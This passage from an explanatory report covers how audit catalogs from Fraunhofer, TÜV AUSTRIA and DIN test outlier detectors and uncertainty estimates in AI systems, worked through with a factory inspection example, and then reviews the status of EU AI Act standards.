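The developer first lists the kinds of input outside the application domain and estimates the harm if the model processes them. The estimate has to cover both the worst possible output and a random one. On the production line, the list might include oil on the camera lens, a product from another line and a worker's hand. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that even a conveyor belt could carry something unexpected, such as a person.

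For each kind of input, the developer chooses a response, sets a limit on how often the detector may fail, and decides how fast it must react. If a hand appears in the image, the belt should stop. If there is oil on the lens, the system could send every product to the inspectors until someone cleans the lens. If the arm that removes products is two meters past the camera and the belt moves at half a meter per second, the system has four seconds to detect an unfamiliar product and move the arm.

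The developer then prepares outlier data that cover everything on the list and measures how often the detector catches the outliers. If the developer can't show full coverage, other data sets can help, preferably from a related application. Such data tend to contain near outliers, which are harder to detect than far ones. A weakness of this test is that a detector would catch every outlier if it flagged every input. The catalog's general list of metrics includes precision and specificity, which would reveal this problem. But the developer doesn't have to set a limit on false alarms, which would use up the inspectors' time on the production line.

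A measured detection rate also depends on chance. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe another audit catalog, first presented in 2021 by the testing and certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, that requires a statistical test. The test starts from the assumption that the system is not good enough, and the developer needs evidence against this. In their example, the required accuracy is 90% and the measured accuracy is 94%. The same calculation works for a detection rate:

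| Outliers in the test | Flagged | Chance of a result this good if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 0.117 |
| 200 | 188 | 0.032 |

With the usual limit of 0.05, only the larger test shows that the detector meets the requirement.

The next step in the Fraunhofer catalog tests extrapolation, for detectors that must also work on inputs nobody listed. The developer splits the available data into parts that differ in meaning or in their statistics, retrains the model without one part, and treats that part as outliers. In the plant, the parts could be scratches, dents, stains and cracks. If the detector flags 90% of the dents, stains and cracks when each is left out of training, but only 40% of the scratches, the average of 77.5% hides how poorly it detects scratches, so the developer should report each part separately.

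This test works like holding out some of CIFAR-10's classes. The outliers come from the same camera as the inliers, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would catch oil on the lens. The test also uses retrained models rather than the one that will run in the plant.

Where possible, the developer also tests the detector under real conditions. If a test goes badly and the developer changes the detector or the test data, the documentation must record both the bad result and the change, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. A detector that is no better than the minimum has up to a 5% chance of passing one test. If a developer tries five such detectors, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes can rise to about 23%.

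Schweighofer and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to divide the limit by the number of tests. With five attempts the limit becomes 0.01, and 188 out of 200 is no longer enough. They also recommend controlling this error when a system has several requirements. But if the system must pass every test, dividing the limit is stricter than necessary, because a system that falls short on one requirement already has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore of passing them all.

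Reusing the same outliers is also a problem, since the developer may adapt the detector to them. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore want to prevent developers from inspecting the test data. The Fraunhofer catalog requires a record of the changes but not a new set of outliers.

### Testing the uncertainty estimate

The developer first decides whether the uncertainty estimate should give levels, such as "certain" and "uncertain", or probabilities. The developer then chooses a metric and a target range, and tests the estimate on data that was not used for training or calibration. Otherwise, a calibration temperature would be tested on the same examples used to set it.

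For probabilities, the catalog lists negative log-likelihood, the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE). ECE would be a bad choice for the production line. A model that reports the same confidence for every product can have a perfect ECE, but the plant then can't tell which products to inspect. A much better metric would be the share of missed defects that reach the inspectors when they examine 3% of all products, but the developer would have to describe and justify it because it isn't on the list. A careful auditor could still reject ECE, because the metric must fit the objectives from the risk analysis.

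Developers can also name subgroups for which the quality of the estimate should stay the same. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that makes more errors on people of color, so its uncertainty should also be higher for them. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a system that detects scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If the system judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, its accuracy is still 80%.

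An uncertainty estimate can have the same fault, because overconfidence on red parts and underconfidence on blue ones can cancel out in the overall ECE. Testing each color separately would reveal this.

Finally, testers trigger the follow-up response under real conditions. In the plant, they could put marked defective products on the belt and check that each one with high uncertainty reaches an inspector. This can expose faults that tests on stored images miss, such as an arm that removes the wrong product after the belt speed changes.

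Marked products can show that the response works, but not that the plant meets its overall target. As in the hospital example, showing that would take about 30,000 finished products with no defects. Even a plant with half the permitted defect rate would pass this test only about 22% of the time. A good plant would be more likely to pass a larger test that allows a few defects, but that test would take inspectors longer.

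The developer must also consider whether several safeguards could fail together. If an outlier detector and an uncertainty estimator each miss 10% of dangerous inputs, 1% get past both if their failures are independent, but 10% do if they miss the same inputs. They could plausibly miss the same inputs if both use features from the same network.

After deployment, the checks continue at intervals that depend on how fast the system's surroundings change. For a system that detects road users, the catalog suggests that a yearly check might cover new kinds, such as people on e-scooters.

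### How the other documents differ

The TÜV AUSTRIA catalog has similar requirements for outliers. The developer must define the unusual scenarios, collect data from each, set the threshold on one part of the data and measure detection on another. The catalog's requirements for ordinary test data are stricter. The definition of the application domain must include instructions for drawing a random sample, so that an outside party can repeat the test.

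For uncertainty, the catalog covers how to choose an estimation method, how to evaluate it and what to do when the estimated uncertainty is high. Since the true uncertainty is usually unknown, Schweighofer and colleagues name three tasks for testing the estimates: choosing which inputs the model should answer, detecting wrong predictions and detecting outliers. The first two suit the production line best, because the inspectors need to see the products that the model gets wrong.

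Schweighofer and colleagues also list typical mistakes from their audits. Some developers had never tested their input checks separately from the rest of the system, and others kept no record of when the fallback took over. Some relied on explanations of a model's decisions to judge how far to trust them, when they needed an uncertainty estimate. These findings suggest that audits can uncover basic omissions. But Schweighofer and colleagues don't report how common the mistakes were, and some of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell such audits.

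*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also called DIN SPEC 92005, is a document from the German standards organization DIN that deals only with uncertainty. Its "Requirements and recommendations" section has twelve headings, including calibration, overconfidence, statistical confidence and integration into the system. The public table of contents lists outlier detection as one application of uncertainty quantification, next to runtime monitoring, whereas Fraunhofer treats outlier detection as a separate risk area. Fraunhofer's approach is safer because an uncertainty estimator can pass its own tests and still fail to flag unfamiliar inputs.

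The calibration metrics are in an annex marked "informative", so they are guidance, not requirements. Another annex covers two use cases, drone landing and traffic sign recognition. The headings alone don't show whether any clause sets a numerical limit.

### What a passed audit establishes

An audit can establish that the developer set criteria in advance, gave reasons for them, and met them on the test data. The evidence is stronger if the auditor runs independent tests instead of relying on the developer's results. But under the Fraunhofer catalog, a system can pass without meeting every criterion. The developer records each shortfall, and it may be accepted in the final assessment, for example if fixing it would create a greater risk elsewhere. A buyer should therefore ask for the list of shortfalls as well as the certificate.

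No audit of this kind can establish that the criteria were sufficient. The outlier tests cover only the cases the developer thought of and any that the extrapolation test adds. If nobody expected a product with a reflective coating, the detector can pass every test and still fail to flag it. The developer also sets the target values, and has an interest in choosing ones the system can meet.

Poretschkin and colleagues have good reason not to set target values themselves, because the same error can be harmless in one application and serious in another. A handwriting recognizer that suggests how to complete a word can acceptably be wrong far more often than one that verifies signatures on contracts. This is a reason to avoid a single value for all systems, but not to avoid separate values for each use. They also cite a German standardization roadmap that sets out such values for machine translation.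 On a scale from 0 to 100 for agreement with a human translation, it recommends at least 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. Experts in a particular industry could set similar limits on missed outliers or silent failures, so that developers no longer choose their own.

### The EU AI Act and its standards

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has binding requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. The 2024 text of Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but not uncertainty estimation or outlier detection.

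These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026, a few days before the requirements would have taken effect. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products already under EU safety law from August 2, 2028. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reported that the European Commission had proposed a delay so that standards and guidelines would be ready first.

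The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for which the Commission has requested standards. The list includes accuracy and robustness but does not mention uncertainty estimation or outlier detection. The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC are covering accuracy and robustness in a single draft, prEN 18229-2. According to the Serbian standards institute's page, *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a comment period closed on January 6, 2026. The project page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a 2026 draft with a publication date of January 2027.

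The public descriptions don't make clear whether the draft covers uncertainty or outliers. DIN's abstract mentions neither, but it may be inaccurate, since it describes the subject as transparency even though the title is "Accuracy and robustness". The Serbian page describes the requirements as high-level and horizontal, meaning they apply across industries. Such a standard could require developers to choose and justify target values, but it could hardly set one value for both a translation program and an aircraft.

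CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the final vote if the public enquiry has a positive result. If the draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry will wait for the next version. If the EU's Official Journal then cites the standard, an annex will match its clauses to legal requirements, and developers can check whether any of the clauses for Article 15 deal with uncertainty or outliers.
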